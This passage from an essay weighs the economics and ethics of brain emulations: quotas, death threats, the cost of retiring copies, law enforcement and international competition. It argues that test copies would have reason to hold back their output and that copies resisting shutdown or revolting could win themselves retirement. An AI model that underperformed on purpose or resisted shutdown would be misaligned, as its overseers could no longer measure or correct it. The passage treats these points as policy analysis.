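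Caplan's explanation of why historical slave owners also used rewards is a better argument. Owners didn't know what each slave could do, so a high quota meant punishing people who were already trying their hardest. An owner who killed everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile would kill 90 percent of the workforce. With emulations, the owner could test copies of a worker first and then set a quota that the worker could meet. However, the test copies would have a reason to hold back if they cared about the copies that came after them, just as factory workers paid by the piece have often worked slowly so that managers wouldn't raise the target.

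Human owners would find it difficult to supervise fast emulations. Peter McCluskey, who commented on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them working for three or four years of their own time between checks, about as long as the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. Emulated managers could check more often, but McCluskey expects them to sympathize with their workers, as human managers do.

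A threat of death also works only on someone who can avoid dying by obeying. The spur that will stop at five o'clock whatever it does can't save itself by meeting its quota, so its owner would have to threaten it with pain, threaten others it cares about, or offer to let it continue. A long-running worker such as Alice is easier to threaten with death, but only if she dreads being ended. An owner who relied on such threats would therefore want workers to keep the dread of death that Bostrom expects employers to select against. In Caplan's economy, competition could fill the world with minds that desperately want to live, because that desire makes them obey.

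### What retirement would cost

An owner who didn't want to rely on fear could pay for copies to retire. Hanson wrote in 2008 that in cultures where emulations weren't slaves, lenders might have to guarantee whatever retirement the emulations insisted on, perhaps immortality at slow speed in a cheap virtual world. But he added that cultures that could avoid these guarantees without many revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage.

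The size of the advantage depends mostly on how long the copy works. If hardware costs $20,000 a year, as before, $400 invested at 5 percent pays for retirement at a thousandth of human speed, and 40 cents pays for retirement at a millionth.

| Working life | Cost of hardware while working | Extra cost of retiring at a thousandth of human speed | Extra cost of retiring at a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
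| 1 hour | $2.28 | 17,500% | 17.5% |
| 1 day | $55 | 730% | 0.7% |
| 1 year | $20,000 | 2% | 0.002% |
| 5 years | $100,000 | 0.4% | 0.0004% |

An Alice who worked for five years could pay for the faster retirement by saving less than half a percent of her wages. If her wages covered only her hardware, she couldn't save anything, so her lender would have to pay for the retirement and charge her more. A rival lender that offered no retirement would then be 0.4 percent cheaper, and would outcompete the first if its copies didn't resist being shut down.

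If copies resisted being shut down, retiring them could be cheaper. Suppose a revolt costs the lender $20,000 per copy in damage and lost work. Spending $400 to retire each copy then pays off if it lowers the chance of a revolt by more than two percentage points. The lower estimates of the revolt rate on slave ships are about that high, and those captives had far less chance of success than programmers who understood the computers they ran on. So a lender might well offer retirement to long-serving workers purely out of self-interest.

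Retirement adds proportionally more to the cost of short tasks. The $400 retirement would cost more than seven times as much as a day's hardware. Even retirement at a millionth of human speed adds 17.5 percent to the cost of a one-hour job. A competitor that offered no retirement would win those jobs unless unwillingness led its spurs to spoil about 15 percent of their work.

These figures assume an ordinary rate of interest. Hanson expects the emulation economy to double every month or even faster, though Caplan puts the chance of that at about one in a million even if emulations exist. If Hanson is right and savings grow as fast as the economy, retirement becomes very cheap for anyone willing to wait. A copy could put $1.67 in an investment that doubled every month and ask its owner to pause it. After eighteen months it would have about $438,000. At 5 percent interest, this would pay for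 life at full human speed from then on, even if the boom had ended, as long as hardware hadn't become more expensive. A one-hour spur that agreed to wait 26 months would need only a cent, plus the cost of storing the file.

The competition that makes owners reluctant to spend money on retired copies would therefore also make those copies very cheap to provide for. But somebody might take the copies' savings. Caplan raises this problem for biological humans, who would live through one year while emulations lived through many generations. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing the humans' wealth, he calculates, the chance would be around 40 percent a year. A paused copy would be just as rich, slow and defenseless. At the same rate, it would have a better than even chance of losing its savings within eighteen months. The Alices' decision to accept such an offer might depend less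 on how much they wanted to live than on how far they trusted everyone else to respect their property.

### Hidden copies and free wage zones

A law could require owners to retire copies, or forbid them to delete any copy that wanted to continue. In a 2006 online debate, Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes disagreed about how much such laws could do. Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book. He thought governments should limit the copying of emulations and regulate their work as they regulate human work, for example by requiring that every emulation spend at least 30 percent of its computing time on itself.

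Hanson replied with an example. Suppose hardware for an emulation costs $1 a year, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An emulation wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, they cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, they cost $10,000 plus whatever he spends on hiding the computers. His copies presumably won't complain. To stop him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or work out from a firm's output how many people it must employ. They would also have to prevent "free wage zones" where the law didn't apply, which Hanson concluded would require global governance. Hughes agreed, but he expected surveillance to become cheap enough for democracies to choose how strictly to enforce such laws, much as trackers in cars could catch every speeding driver if the public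 wanted them to.

Hanson's argument is weaker against a right to retire than against a high minimum wage. He says the temptation to break a rule grows as the rule moves further from what an unregulated market would produce. John Smith saves $99 per worker each year by evading the wage law. At the same hardware price and 5 percent interest, a retirement at a thousandth of human speed has a one-time cost of two cents. Few employers would risk punishment to avoid that cost, unless they used huge numbers of spurs.

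The witnesses would also behave differently. John's copies keep his secret because they want the business to succeed, but an Alice whose employer was about to delete her illegally would have a strong reason to report it. She couldn't testify after being deleted, so inspectors would need a register of every copy anyone started, and proof that each one was still running, in storage or retired. Giulio Prisco, who commented on the 2006 debate, thought that something like the software that protects films and music from piracy might keep people from enslaving uploads, but he expected crackers to find ways around it.

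### Whether anyone would pass such a law

Caplan doubts that people would care enough about emulations to support laws like these. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, make the moral case for protecting emulations. They describe Emma, an emulation that an imaginary company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company deletes many copies of her in the process of making her safe and useful. Under common morality, destroying a person usually wrongs them seriously, and Bradley and Saad think the obvious excuses fail. The company can't plead self-defense, because most of the copies threaten nobody and the company created whatever danger they pose. They compare deleting Emma preemptively to assassinating innocent scientists who might one day misuse what they know. They also argue that even a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter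 as much as a human's would be enough to require a justification for deleting her.

Hanson would reply that the copies would not exist without the system that ends them. He told Shulman that possible people, if they could take part in the deal, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defense, that the good in Emma's life makes up for the harm, and borrow an answer from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Having once helped a colleague get a raise of more than $1,000 doesn't justify stealing $1,000 from her. An Alice could likewise be glad that someone had started her and still be wronged when they deleted her. But Hanson could say that the two events are more closely linked in her case, since the lender would never have paid for her without the right to evict her. That reply is fair if the lender would otherwise have lost money on her, but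 weak if the lender could have retired her for $400.

A company might also say that if it treated emulations well, a crueler competitor would take over the market. Bradley and Saad point out that this reasoning helps create the situation it describes, because every company that acts on it adds to the pressure on the rest. They are right that it is a bad excuse when every company uses it, but a single company that ignored it could still go out of business. Good intentions would therefore help most if they led to a rule that bound everyone.

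Bradley and Saad note that even if a careful company used Emma where the law protected her, this could lead to her being used where it didn't. An owner could send her file abroad in seconds. Countries might also compete for business by offering weak protection.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses farming to show how competition can produce a result that nobody had to prefer. Early farmers were probably less healthy than the hunter-gatherers they displaced, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory. Assadi thinks only three things could prevent competition from deciding the future in this way: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a society keep customs that make it less competitive without being conquered. Hanson and Hughes did not consider the last possibility,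 in which a country that could defend itself might protect its copies even if the rest of the world did not.

The advantage defenders would need depends on how much the law slows their country's growth. Suppose two equal countries have economies that grow in two-week rounds. If a right to retire slows one country's growth by 2 percent per round, its rival's economy will be about 1.7 times as large after a year and 2.8 times as large after two. By an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength, so the protective country might hold out. If the law instead banned spurs, and spurs multiplied growth by 2.4 per round as in the earlier example, the rival's economy would be almost 200 times as large within twelve weeks. Retirement for workers like the Alices could therefore survive in a divided world much more easily than protection for spurs.

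A powerful country could also try to impose its law on the others. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, then spent six decades using its navy and diplomats to suppress everyone else's. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that this cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year. The campaign succeeded, although the trade was profitable and rivals were happy to take it over, but traders shipped about three million more Africans before the trade ended. Britain stayed the strongest naval power throughout, whereas in an economy that doubled every month, the country that led when the campaign began might be far behind within a year.
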